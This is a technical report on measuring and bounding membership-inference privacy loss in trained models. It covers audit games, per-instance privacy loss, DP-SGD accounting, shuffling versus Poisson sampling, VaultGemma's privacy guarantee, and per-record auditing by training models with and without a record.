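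A single release can still be evidence about a single record, and the log-likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. The clinic's published figure of 41.8 was about 3.7 times as likely with the target as without. *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy* (2021) calls the log-likelihood ratio the "ex-post" per-instance privacy loss, because it depends on the outcome as well as on the record and the dataset. *Per-instance Differential Privacy* (2017) fixes the record and the dataset but covers all the outcomes the procedure might produce. For a neural network, nobody can calculate the two likelihoods directly, so estimating the ratio for even one released model means training more models with and without the record.

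Publishing the ratio alongside the output can also undo the protection. For the clinic, the log-likelihood ratio equals the published figure, minus the sum of the others' values, minus 1/2. Suppose a person whose value is 1 knows that they are not in the data. If the clinic tells them both the figure of 41.8 and their ratio of 1.3, they can calculate the exact sum, without the noise, as 41.8 − 1.3 − 0.5 = 40. *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy* describes the general form of this attack and develops a way to publish an estimate of the loss instead.

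An auditor can also consider all the training records together. Negoescu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Epsilon*, propose a metric called Epsilon\*, which uses the fixed-model game. The auditor computes the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, on the training records and on other records from the same population, then finds the share of each group with a loss below each of many thresholds. Epsilon\* is the smallest ε for which all the resulting error rates satisfy the (ε, δ) inequalities. If 10% of the training records fall below some threshold but only 2% of the others do, and δ is close to zero, then Epsilon\* is at least log 5, or about 1.6. The calculation needs only the model's predictions and no retraining.

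Epsilon\* resembles the ε of differential privacy, but its probabilities come from drawing a record at random, whereas those in differential privacy come from training. It doesn't show what the model would have looked like without one patient, and its value for one model is not a lower bound on the procedure's ε. Negoescu and colleagues define a version of the metric for the whole procedure, which is a valid lower bound, and prove that it can't exceed the logarithm of the average of e^(Epsilon\*) over all the models the procedure might produce. One model can therefore have a high value even when the bound for the procedure is low, if most other runs would have scored lower.

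The team computed Epsilon\* for more than 500 models trained on two public datasets. It fell when they trained with differential privacy, and it was always below the ε used in training. The first result is good evidence that the metric responds to privacy protection. The second is weaker evidence, because a metric that was always near zero would also be below ε. The largest ratios tend to occur at extreme thresholds that very few records reach. To stabilize these ratios, the team fitted normal curves to the transformed losses instead of counting records, so the highest values depend on the shape of the fitted curves where there is the least data.

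### Separating leakage from the observer's ignorance

In the clinic example, the adversary knew every other patient's value. Suppose instead that the adversary knows only that the 99 other patients' values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This is the fixed-record game, because the other data are redrawn each round.

A uniform value between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the sum of the 99 values has a variance of 99/12, or 8.25. The clinic's noise adds 1, for a total of 9.25. The published figure therefore has a mean of 49.5 without the target and 50.5 with it, and a standard deviation of √9.25, about 3.04, in both cases. The sum of so many uniform values is very close to normal, so the formulas for a Gaussian shift still apply, with an effective μ of 1/3.04, or 0.33.

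| Noise added by the clinic | Are the others' values known? | Effective μ | Best accuracy at even odds | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1 | Yes | 1 | 69.1% | 9.2% |
| Standard deviation 1 | No | 0.33 | 56.5% | 2.3% |
| None | Yes | No finite value | 100% | 100% |
| None | No | 0.35 | 56.9% | 2.4% |

Without noise, an observer who knows the other values sees exactly 40 or 41 and is always right, while one who doesn't know them does hardly better than before. An audit that used only the second observer would rate the two clinics as almost equally private, although one of them offers no protection against a well-informed observer.

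The observer's ignorance accounts for 8.25 of the total variance of 9.25 behind the 2.3%, and the clinic controls only the remaining 1. The observer can also learn more after the release, for example if another database leaks or patients compare notes. Against an observer who learns 90 of the 99 values, the effective μ is 0.76, and the observer finds 5.8% of members at the same false positive rate. More noise makes the observer's knowledge matter less. At a noise standard deviation of 10, μ is 0.10 if the other values are known and 0.096 if they are not. Differential privacy does not count ignorance as protection, although some relaxed versions do, as the next section discusses.

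Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, analyse the fixed-record game for published averages. In their version, the target replaces a random record, so the dataset keeps its size and the privacy loss depends on how far the target lies from the population average. They find that even an exact average has some "inherent privacy", meaning a finite effective μ. That holds only if the observer doesn't know the other records, as the clinic without noise illustrates.

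The observer's ignorance of other records also protects people much less when a release contains many numbers. If d exact averages over n people are published, Azize and Basu's formula gives a typical person an effective μ of √(d/n), assuming that the attributes are independent and the observer knows the population averages. Their experiments used an n of 1,000 and a d of 5,000, so μ is about 2.2. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best test would then find 46% of members, even if the observer knew none of the other records. Homer and colleagues' attack on pooled DNA worked for the same reason.

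A trained model also releases a great deal of information, but the observer's knowledge still makes a large difference. Ye and colleagues tested several attacks on a classifier of shopping records, using the same 500 members and 500 non-members and setting the false positive rate to about 5% each time. An attack that used a single loss threshold for all records found 6.6% of the members, so an auditor who ran only that attack would have concluded that the model barely leaked. An attack that set a separate threshold for each record, using other models trained on similar data, found 20.4%. An attack that knew all the other training records found 81.6%.

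An adversary benefits from more knowledge only if it can use that knowledge in the game. When Guépin and colleagues gave their attack on Synthpop the full target dataset, its average AUC rose from 0.601 to 0.792 in the fixed-dataset game. In the game with redrawn data, the AUC rose only from 0.600 to 0.636 when the adversary had all the evaluation datasets but didn't know which one had produced a given model.

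An attacker's knowledge of the population matters, as well as their knowledge of particular records. Attackers usually learn about the population from reference records, which are drawn from it but aren't in the training set. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (Haghifam, Smith and Ullman, 2025) studies how many reference records are needed to attack a published average of n records with many attributes. If the attacker doesn't know how the attributes vary together, a successful attack can require on the order of n + n²ρ² reference records, where ρ is the size of the extra error in the published average relative to the natural spread of the data. With 1,000 training records and ρ = 0.1, that is roughly 11,000, ignoring constant factors. An attacker who knows how the attributes vary together may need only about 100.

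Practical attacks use about as many reference records as training records, mostly to set a threshold. Haghifam and colleagues prove that this many isn't always enough, and conclude that current audits may underestimate the risk from someone who knows the population very well. Their proof concerns averages of normally distributed data with noise shaped to match the population, so it doesn't show that any particular audit of a neural network underestimates the risk.

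### When training is deterministic

The clinic without noise is deterministic, which means the same data always produce the same output. Some ways of training boosted decision trees are also deterministic, as is any training run whose random seed the observer knows. The with-world and the without-world then contain one model each. If removing the record doesn't change the model, the record leaks nothing. Otherwise, an observer who knows everything else can retrain without the record, compare the results, and always tell whether it was used, so no finite ε holds with any δ below 1.

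For a deterministic procedure, the fixed-dataset game therefore gives an all-or-nothing answer for each record. The answer is correct for an observer who sees the weights and knows the rest of the data, but it does not distinguish a model whose weights changed only in the eighth decimal place from one that has memorised the record.

The auditor can get a graded number in two ways, by redrawing the other data, as in the second clinic example, or by comparing members with non-members on the one model, as Epsilon\* does. Either number can be useful for ranking models or finding exposed records, but neither supports a claim about the procedure's ε, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of data and not from the training. Negoescu and colleagues say that their metric, Epsilon\*, can be calculated for deterministic boosted trees but then gives no bound on the privacy of the training procedure.

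Training most neural networks involves randomness, so the same dataset can produce different models, whether or not it includes the record. The fixed-dataset game therefore returns a graded result. This randomness wasn't designed to hide a record, and it helps hide one only as long as the observer can't find out the seed.

### Predictions, final weights or every training step

The observer's access to the model matters separately from background knowledge. Salem and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where the observer can only submit inputs and read predictions, from white-box access, where the observer has the weights. A grey-box observer is in between and might know the model's architecture or the public model that the developer started from. Some observers see more than the final weights. For example, when several hospitals train a model together, participants may receive the weights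 after every training step.

Predictions can be computed from the final weights, and the final weights are the last entry in a log of all the training steps. Further processing can't make it easier to tell whether the model was trained with the record, so the best attack on the predictions can't beat the best attack on the weights, and that attack can't beat the best attack on the full log. A guarantee that covers every step therefore also covers the weights and the predictions. But a low score for an attack on predictions doesn't limit how much an attacker could learn from the weights.

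Black-box access also varies. Some services return a probability for each possible answer, others return only the most likely answer, and many limit the number of queries. In the clinic example, suppose the observer knows the other values, but the clinic announces only whether its noisy sum is above 40.5. The observer's best accuracy is still 69.1%, because 40.5 is the best threshold for accuracy. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate falls from 9.2% to 2.2%, because the observer can no longer pick out the few very high sums that most strongly indicate the target's presence. An audit that reported only accuracy would miss this reduction in privacy loss.

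A developer can't always count on access staying limited. If a model runs on customers' phones, anyone able to extract the weights has them, and an outsider may be able to copy a black-box model by querying it and then study the copy. An audit should therefore assume the most access an observer might eventually get.

Access to every step simplifies the analysis in one respect. Each step of DP-SGD, the noisy training method that the next section describes, publishes a noisy average of the records' contributions. Azize and Basu point out that an observer who sees all the steps faces the same problem as one who attacks a published average, so their results suggest auditing with the records whose contributions lie furthest from the others'.

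### Errors in the setup and how they show

The most common error in the two games that compare different records is to take members and non-members from different populations. An adversary can then win without using the model, as in Ye and colleagues' example where all the members are red. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) finds this problem in tests of large models trained on web data. Researchers often use pages from before a cutoff date as members and later pages as non-members, so an adversary can succeed by guessing when a text was written. Small differences in how researchers collected the two sets can have the same effect.

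The check is to run a test that uses only the records. If the test beats chance, the attack's score partly reflects the difference between the two sets. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* warns that sets which look alike on average may still differ in their outliers. The check should therefore include low false positive rates, where a few outliers can account for the whole result. This error can't arise when the game fixes the record, because the adversary receives the same record whichever way the coin falls.

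Salem and colleagues show that a game with mismatched populations mixes membership inference with property inference. Property inference is learning a general fact about the training data, such as which hospital the data came from. That fact may be sensitive, but learning it doesn't measure the privacy loss of one record.

A subtler version of the error occurs when the auditor, as a precaution, excludes every record in the training set from the non-members. Suppose half the population consists of identical records, as might happen if most healthy people answer a short questionnaire the same way. The training set will almost certainly contain that common record, so the record can never appear as a non-member. An adversary who answers "member" whenever it appears will identify about half the members and never mislabel a non-member. This gives an advantage of about 50 percentage points without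 using the model, which the same check would reveal.

Setting the attack's threshold on the wrong population can make the result too high or too low. Suppose an adversary assumes that the clinic's other patients average 0.5 and, to get a false positive rate of 1%, answers "member" when the published sum exceeds 56.6. If the patients really average 0.4, with the same spread, sums that high almost never occur, so the attack finds nobody and the clinic looks perfectly private. If they average 0.6, the adversary answers "member" in about 82% of the rounds without the target. Auditors should measure the false positive rate on known non-members, because this error moves it far from the intended 1%.

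Reusing random seeds can cause an error specific to the games that retrain. If an auditor uses one seed for every model trained with the record and another for every model trained without it, each group consists of copies of a single model. An attack can then separate the two groups perfectly even if the record had no effect. The auditor can detect this error by checking for identical models within a group and avoid it by using a fresh seed for every run.

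## Bounding the loss in advance with differential privacy

An audit measures the privacy loss only for the records, datasets and attacks the auditor tries. Differential privacy bounds the maximum loss over all possible records, datasets and attacks. The bound follows from the training algorithm, so a developer can set it before seeing any data or training a model.

For the clinic's noisy sum, the maximum is the μ of 1 from the second section, whatever the data. Dong and colleagues prove that no smaller μ is correct, because a patient with a value of 1 makes the trade-off curve equal the limit at every false positive rate.

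The differential privacy guarantee holds whatever the observer knows. It also holds after later processing, such as compressing the model or training it further on other data, as long as that processing doesn't use the original records again.

Losses from several releases add up predictably. Suppose the clinic publishes a noisy sum every week for four weeks, each time for a different measurement and with fresh noise. An observer who knows the other patients' values can subtract them and average the four results. If the target's value is always 1, the average still shifts by 1, but its noise has a standard deviation of only 1/2, so μ is 2. In general,

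μ_total = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_T²).

Dong and colleagues show that this holds even if the clinic chooses each release after seeing the earlier ones. Adding the values of ε gives a much more pessimistic bound. Each weekly sum has an ε of 4.4 at δ = 10^-5, so four of them would add up to an ε of 17.6 at δ = 4 × 10^-5. A μ of 2 corresponds to an ε of only about 10, even at the smaller δ of 10^-5. The difference grows with the number of releases, and training a neural network can involve thousands of them.

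### Clipping and noise in DP-SGD

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the program computes a gradient for each record in a small batch. The gradient is the change to the weights that would most quickly reduce the model's error on that record. The program then adjusts the weights along the average gradient. A single odd record can have a very large gradient, so no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide that record's effect.

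DP-SGD, the differentially private version, limits each record's influence first and adds the noise afterwards. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, set out the steps:

1. **Sampling.** Draw a batch of records at random.
2. **Clipping.** Compute the gradient g of each record separately. If it is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C by multiplying it by C/‖g‖.
3. **Noise.** Sum the clipped gradients, then add an independent normal draw with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
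4. **Update.** Divide the result by the intended batch size and adjust the weights.

Each step computes a noisy sum like the clinic's, but of clipped gradients instead of patients' values. Removing one record from the batch changes the sum by a vector of length at most C, and the noise has a standard deviation of σC in every direction, so μ for that step is at most 1/σ. The algorithm divides the sum by the intended batch size because the actual size could reveal whether the record was in the batch.

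The number of weights in the model doesn't affect the calculation, because the strongest observer can subtract the other records' gradients and look only along the direction of the target's gradient. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (van Dijk and Ertan, 2026) explains that the observation in each step then reduces to a single number, drawn from a normal distribution that is either centred on 0 or shifted by up to 1/σ.

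Random sampling adds protection because a record can't influence a step that doesn't use it. Suppose the clinic tosses a fair coin for each patient and includes only those who get heads, and the observer still knows what the others contributed. The target is left out of the sum in half of the with-world releases, so those releases have the same distribution as releases from the without-world. The threshold that gave a true positive rate of 9.2% at a false positive rate of 1% now gives a true positive rate of (9.2% + 1%)/2, or 5.1%.

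If a record joins the batch with probability p, the likelihood ratio for one step is

1 − p + p · (the ratio if the record were certain to be in the batch).

This is never below 1 − p. A single step therefore can't provide strong evidence that the record is absent from the dataset, because the record might have been left out of that batch.

### Adding up the steps of a training run

A privacy accountant is a program that combines the steps into an overall guarantee. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) describes how current accountants work. The accountant first computes the distribution of the log-likelihood ratio for a single step in the worst case. Every step uses fresh noise, so the log-likelihood ratios of the steps add up like independent random numbers. The accountant computes the distribution of their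 total with a fast Fourier transform, then uses Sarwate and colleagues' formula from the second section to calculate δ for every ε.

Older accountants added Rényi divergences order by order and converted the total to ε and δ at the end. The addition is exact, but the conversion always loses some precision, so these accountants give a larger ε than necessary. Newer accountants leave little room for improvement, because their limits nearly match the privacy loss measured in attacks where the attacker may design the whole training set.

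Gomez and colleagues analyse a training run for a classifier of 50,000 small photographs. The run has 2,000 steps and a noise multiplier σ of 9.4, and each photograph has about a 33% chance of joining each batch. If every photograph took part in every step, μ would be √2000/9.4, or 4.8. Each photograph joins about 655 steps, so for an observer who knew which ones, μ would be √655/9.4, or 2.7. The accountant gives a μ of 1.57, which is lower than 2.7 only because the observer doesn't know which steps used the photograph.

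For many small steps, there is also an approximate formula:

μ ≈ p · √( T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1) ),

where T is the number of steps. It gives 1.56 for this run. The formula is useful for planning. When σ is large, doubling it roughly halves μ, while training for four times as many steps doubles μ. But approximations of this kind can understate the loss, so a guarantee should rest on the accountant's value.

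### Why Poisson sampling and shuffling differ

The accountant's calculation assumes Poisson sampling, in which every record joins every batch independently with the same probability. Batch sizes therefore vary, and a record may appear in several consecutive batches or in none. Most training software instead shuffles the records and splits them into batches of equal size, so each record appears exactly once per pass through the data (an epoch).

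Shuffling makes the batches depend on each other. An observer who can tell that a record was in none of the first nine of ten batches knows that it is in the tenth. The total privacy loss therefore can't be calculated as if the steps were independent, and nobody has an exact formula for it.

Shuffling can expose the target more than Poisson sampling does. Suppose an epoch has 1,000 batches and so little noise that the observer can recognise any batch containing the target. With shuffling, the target appears in exactly one batch, so the observer always detects it. With Poisson sampling at p = 1/1,000, there is a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance that no batch contains the target and the observer has nothing to detect.

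Noise helps only if some of the other batches look as unusual as the target's. The largest of M standard normal draws is typically around √(2 ln M), and the target shifts its own batch by 1/σ. Van Dijk and Ertan accordingly report that σ below 1/√(2 ln M), which is 0.27 for 1,000 batches, can't give meaningful privacy in a single epoch. They also derive a privacy guarantee that requires σ to be at least √(3/ln M), or 0.66 for 1,000 batches.

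The paper's positive result concerns random allocation, in which each record is independently assigned at random to one of the M batches. This closely resembles shuffling but is easier to analyse. In the paper's worked example, σ is 1, and 11.4 million records go into 1.14 million batches of about ten. After one epoch, no test's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than one percentage point. This bound is pessimistic, since a numerical check in the paper finds that the largest possible gap is about a twentieth of that.

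Random allocation places each record in exactly one batch, so it fails when noise is near zero, just as shuffling does. It therefore can't beat Poisson sampling at every noise level, although *Better Batches, Better Privacy* (2026) cites empirical evidence that it seems better outright. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) extends its limits on low noise from shuffling to Poisson sampling, up to constant factors.

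Many developers shuffle their data but report the ε for Poisson sampling. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the true ε can be substantially larger, and *Scalable DP-SGD* extended the result from one epoch to many. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) confirmed the gap with attacks on a small image classifier. At a stated ε of 1.0 and a batch size of 100, the loss was at least 3.46. With batches of 1,000, the attack reached only 0.96, which is consistent with the stated value.

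Comparing the two methods also requires a suitable definition of neighbouring datasets. Removing a record from a shuffled dataset would leave one batch short, so researchers replace the record with a blank one whose gradient is always zero. Annamalai and colleagues note that for Poisson sampling this "zero-out" convention is equivalent to adding or removing a record, so the values of ε are comparable with those in this report.

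Developers can avoid the mismatch by training with Poisson sampling. Its variable batch sizes slow down hardware optimized for fixed ones, but *Scalable DP-SGD* describes a workaround. The program sets a maximum batch size, fills smaller batches with dummy records of zero weight, and randomly drops records from larger ones. The privacy accounting includes a correction for the rare batches that exceed the maximum. For the same σ, models trained this way were about as accurate as models trained on shuffled data. Google used this method to train a language model with a billion weights, and its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), reports that padding made up less than 2% of the total batch size.

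### The distance between the maximum and one record's loss

The guarantee for the clinic's sum is a μ of 1, but a patient whose value is 0.2 has a μ of only 0.2. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best test detects this patient 1.7% of the time, while the guarantee allows 9.2%. At δ = 10^-5, the patient's ε is about 0.7 and the guaranteed ε is 4.4. Similarly, in DP-SGD, a record whose gradient norm is a tenth of the clipping limit has a tenth of the maximum μ in every step that includes it.

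The target's privacy loss can also depend on the other records. Suppose the clinic publishes the largest value among its patients, plus noise with standard deviation 1, and the target's value is 0.9. Removing the target lowers the maximum by 0.9 if everyone else's value is 0, but doesn't change it if another patient's value is 0.95. The target's μ is therefore 0.9 in the worst dataset for that person and 0 in a dataset that contains the 0.95.

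*Per-instance Differential Privacy* sorts definitions by what they hold fixed. The last column applies this to the noisy maximum:

| Guarantee | Dataset | Record | μ for the noisy maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard differential privacy | Worst case | Worst case | 1 |
| Personalised differential privacy | Worst case | Fixed (value 0.9) | 0.9 |
| Per-instance differential privacy | Fixed (contains 0.95) | Fixed (value 0.9) | 0 |

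How much the distinction matters depends on what the procedure computes. In a simple count, each person changes the result by exactly 1, so the standard guarantee is accurate for everyone. For a fitted model, the guarantee can overstate a person's privacy loss by orders of magnitude. *Per-instance Differential Privacy* finds that in linear regression, a record's loss depends on how unusual its input values are and how badly a model fitted without the record predicts its outcome. An unusual patient with a surprising outcome therefore loses much more privacy than a typical patient with a typical outcome, who loses almost none.

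For a fixed record, the loss also depends on which model training produces. *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy* calculates it for a logistic regression, which separates two groups of points with a line. When the noise barely moves the line, the points nearest to it have the largest losses because they most influence where it lies. The badly classified points have the largest losses if the noise turns the line far from its best position, which is extremely unlikely at any sensible setting.

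**Individual accounting** uses these differences during training. Suppose the clinic publishes a new sum every week with noise of standard deviation 5, and promises that each patient's total μ will never exceed 1. Under standard accounting, the clinic must assume that someone might have a value of 1 every week. That person's squared μ would grow by 1/25 a week, so the clinic must stop after 25 weeks. Under individual accounting, the clinic tracks each patient's total and leaves a patient out once another week would push that total over the limit. Someone with a value of 0.2 every week could stay for 625 weeks.

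Feldman and Zrnic (2021) proved in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* that such a scheme stays within its Rényi divergence budget even when earlier outputs determine later computations. They applied it to noisy gradient descent, where records with small gradients use their budgets slowly. Their bounds are personalised but not per-instance, since they use the record's own contribution and don't rely on the other records to hide it.

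*Gradients Look Alike* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2023) analyses DP-SGD in a way that takes the other records into account. An update reveals little about a record if other records in the dataset would have produced similar updates. The paper bounds this effect at each step and develops a new rule for combining the steps. On common image benchmarks, many records had a provably much smaller loss than the standard guarantee suggests, and records with similar neighbours were better protected than outliers. An attack that fails on such records is therefore not necessarily weak. But these bounds hold for a particular training set, and they offer no protection against someone who can choose what else goes into it.

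Individual privacy losses can be sensitive even when the model is not. If the clinic tells the target that the noisy maximum has a μ of 0 for them, the target learns that another patient has a value of at least 0.9. *Per-instance Differential Privacy* recommends that the data holder keep these losses confidential, even from the people they describe. It also warns against adjusting the noise to the per-instance loss, because the amount of noise would then depend on the data and could reveal information about it.

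*Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy* proposes a safer way to inform people about their privacy loss. For certain models, including logistic regression, the data holder publishes a function that anyone can apply to their own record. The function uses only that record and quantities that already have noise added, and it returns an upper bound on the person's loss that holds with high probability. Publishing the function uses a little more of the privacy budget. People who aren't in the dataset can also use it, so receiving an answer doesn't reveal membership.

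### Guarantees that assume a less informed observer

Assuming that the observer knows less also gives a smaller bound. In *Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (2022), Izzo, Yoon and colleagues assume that the training set is a random selection from a larger pool, and bound how often an attacker can correctly guess whether a record was selected. In *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023), Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci bound the whole trade-off curve for a realistic attacker. They find that ordinary gradient descent provides some of this protection without added noise.

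The case for these definitions is strong where their assumptions hold. Differential privacy can require enough noise to ruin a model's accuracy, and much of that noise protects against an observer who may not exist. In the previous section, the effective μ was only 0.35 for an observer who didn't know the other 99 patients' values, even when the clinic published the exact sum. A relaxed guarantee would let the clinic skip the noise. A guarantee that "nobody can guess right more than 57% of the time" is also easier to explain than an ε and a δ.

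Protection that relies on what an observer doesn't know can fail after a second release. Suppose the clinic publishes the exact sum on Monday, the target asks to be left out of future figures, and the clinic publishes the exact sum of the other 99 values on Tuesday. Monday's release has an effective μ of 0.35, and Tuesday's, taken alone, has a μ of 0 because it doesn't involve the target. But subtracting Tuesday's sum from Monday's gives the target's exact value. Both releases relied on the observer not knowing the same 99 values, which no longer protects the target once both sums are public. If the clinic had added its usual noise to each sum, the two releases together would have had a μ of at most 1.

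A limit on average accuracy can also leave some patients completely exposed. The hospital that publishes 10 of its 1,000 records in full would satisfy a limit of 51%.

A similar analysis can also explain why models with a large ε often resist attacks. Large values are common in practice. *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy* cites a study that found Apple allowed a daily ε as high as 6 on one version of its desktop system and 14 on one version of its phone system. In *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?*, Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) define a privacy measure that includes the attacker's uncertainty about the other records. They show that this measure is often far smaller than ε for two basic procedures, one of which adds Gaussian noise.

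If the clinic reduces the standard deviation of its noise to 0.25, μ rises to 4 and ε to about 24 at δ = 10^-5, which guarantees practically nothing. For an observer who doesn't know the other patients' values, the effective μ is still only 0.35. This explains why an attack might fail, but it is a poor reason to add so little noise, because the protection comes almost entirely from values that the clinic doesn't control. Still, unlike a relaxed guarantee with no noise, a guarantee with a large ε remains valid if the observer does know the other values, and it composes with other releases, so the developer at least has a bound on the worst-case privacy loss.

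### Reporting μ instead of a single ε

A single (ε, δ) pair can understate a trained model's privacy protection, as it did for the clinic's sum. For the photograph classifier with a μ of 1.57, Gomez and colleagues find that no attack can have a true positive rate above 61% at a false positive rate of 10%. Someone who knew only that ε is about 7.5 at δ = 10^-5 would calculate a limit of 99.95%, because by the shallow line from the second section, the attacker must miss at least e^(−7.5) · (1 − 0.1), or 0.05%, of the members.

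The table compares the two kinds of limit at a false positive rate of 1%, assuming a Gaussian trade-off curve.

| ε at δ = 10^-5 | μ | Highest true positive rate, from μ | Highest true positive rate, from (ε, δ) alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 8.0% | 55% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 26% | 99.97% |

Values of ε are also hard to compare when δ differs, and people often choose δ according to the size of the dataset. With Gaussian noise, an ε of 8 at δ = 10^-9 corresponds to a μ of 1.26, whereas an ε of 6 at δ = 10^-5 corresponds to a μ of 1.31. The procedure with the larger ε is therefore slightly more private at every false positive rate.

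Gomez and colleagues recommend computing the full trade-off curve with an accountant, then reporting the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve lies on or below it everywhere. This μ is a valid guarantee even if the two curves have different shapes, though it may overstate the privacy loss. They measure the overstatement by how far the true curve would have to move down and to the left to lie on or below the reported one. If that distance is less than 0.01, the reported μ overstates the best attacker's membership advantage by at most two percentage points. As a rule of thumb, DP-SGD meets this standard when σ is at least 2 and training lasts at least 400 steps. The method also works outside machine learning, and gives a μ of 2.70 for the procedure that protected the 2020 US census.

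Some procedures have no finite μ (see the second section), and a single (ε, δ) pair with δ above 0 doesn't rule that out. The table above therefore doesn't help with an old paper that reports ε and δ but not the training procedure.

Kulynych and Honkela's cautious rule, μ ≈ ε/5, helps an organisation that already has a limit on ε with δ = 0 choose a comparable μ, so ε = 1 becomes μ = 0.2. They suggest that ε/3 may be enough if rare events don't matter. The rule is for setting a new budget and shouldn't be used to convert an existing ε guarantee into μ. A procedure known only to satisfy ε = 1 with δ = 0 might be randomised response, for which Gomez and colleagues' formula gives μ = 1.23, about six times the rule's value. The values differ because Gaussian noise occasionally produces very strong evidence and randomised response never does, so a Gaussian procedure needs a low μ to match randomised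 response on rare events. Converting an existing guarantee requires a μ high enough that the Gaussian curve lies under randomised response's curve at moderate error rates, where randomised response is weakest.

### What private training achieves so far

VaultGemma, Google's model with a billion weights, was the largest open-weight language model trained entirely with differential privacy as of October 2025. It guarantees an ε of at most 2.0 at a δ of at most 1.1 × 10^-10, where a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words).

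VaultGemma's noise multiplier was only 0.61, which gives a μ of 1.6 for each step a sequence took part in. The model trained for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences. Its dataset held 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence probably took part in about four steps. For an observer who knew which steps those were, μ would be about 3.3, which Dong and colleagues consider basically not private. The small ε therefore depends on the observer not knowing the batches, so it mattered that Google really used a form of Poisson sampling. The noise multiplier is also far below the 2 in Gomez and colleagues' rule of thumb, so a single μ may not describe this model well.

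The guarantee cost a good deal of accuracy. *VaultGemma* compares the model with Gemma 3, a newer Google model of the same size that trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, a slightly larger one from about five years earlier:

| Accuracy on | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
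| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Differential privacy does not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design and data. *VaultGemma*, Google Research's blog post announcing the model, says that the added noise also makes training less stable and requires much larger batches and more computation.

Training on public data first can make private image classifiers much more accurate. Gomez and colleagues reproduce results from 2022 for the collection of 50,000 small photographs. Models trained only on that collection reached 57% accuracy at ε = 1 and 81% at ε = 8, while models first trained on the public ImageNet collection reached 95% and 97%. On ImageNet itself, private training from scratch reached 32% at ε = 8, compared with 87% after earlier training on a much larger collection. When a model has had earlier training,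 the guarantee covers only the data from the private stage. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, because it may already have memorised personal details from the earlier data.

A guarantee for one sequence also gives only a weak bound for text that appears many times. Google's team found no memorisation when they gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead used some 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for a Gemma 2 model with two billion weights and no differential privacy. They couldn't check whether the passages were in VaultGemma's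 training data, which Google hasn't published. The result is consistent with the guarantee, which treats every copy of a sequence as a separate record, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times.

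## Measuring one record's loss by training with and without it

A guarantee for every record doesn't show which records a model actually exposes. Anyone who can run the training procedure can measure this directly for a single record:

1. Fix the record and the rest of the dataset.
2. Train many models with the record and many without it, using a fresh random seed each time.
3. Query every model on the record and turn its prediction into one number, the score.
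4. Compare the two sets of scores.

Suppose the record is a blurred chest X-ray from a patient with pneumonia. Models trained without it typically give the correct diagnosis a probability of 27%, and models trained with it 88%. A convenient score is the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), which is about −1 for 27% and 2 for 88%. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, training on the X-ray shifts the score by 3, so the formulas for a Gaussian shift apply with μ = 3. An observer who accepts a false positive rate of 1% would correctly identify 75% of the models trained with the X-ray.

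The loss on the record, −log p, would put the models in the same order, because both scores depend only on p. The log-odds have the advantage of being roughly normal, unlike the probabilities, as Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) note in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*. Both scores discard most of the information in the model, so an observer with the weights may be better able to detect the record than the measurement suggests.

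The main drawback is that the method requires training many models. If an auditor trains 1,000 models without the record, only about one of them will cross a threshold meant for a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is too few to check that rate. A few dozen models are enough to reasonably estimate the mean and standard deviation of each group and fit a normal curve to it. But the result at low false positive rates then depends on whether the curve has the right shape in the tails, where there are almost no data. To test another record, the auditor can reuse the models trained on the full dataset but must train new ones without that record.

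### Why each record needs its own threshold

The simplest attacks avoid retraining by comparing every record's loss with the same threshold. This works badly when some records are much easier to classify than others. Suppose half the hospital's X-rays are like the blurred one, and the other half are sharp images that models classify confidently. The sharp images have average log-odds of 5.0 when the model hasn't trained on them and 5.2 when it has, again with a standard deviation of 1.

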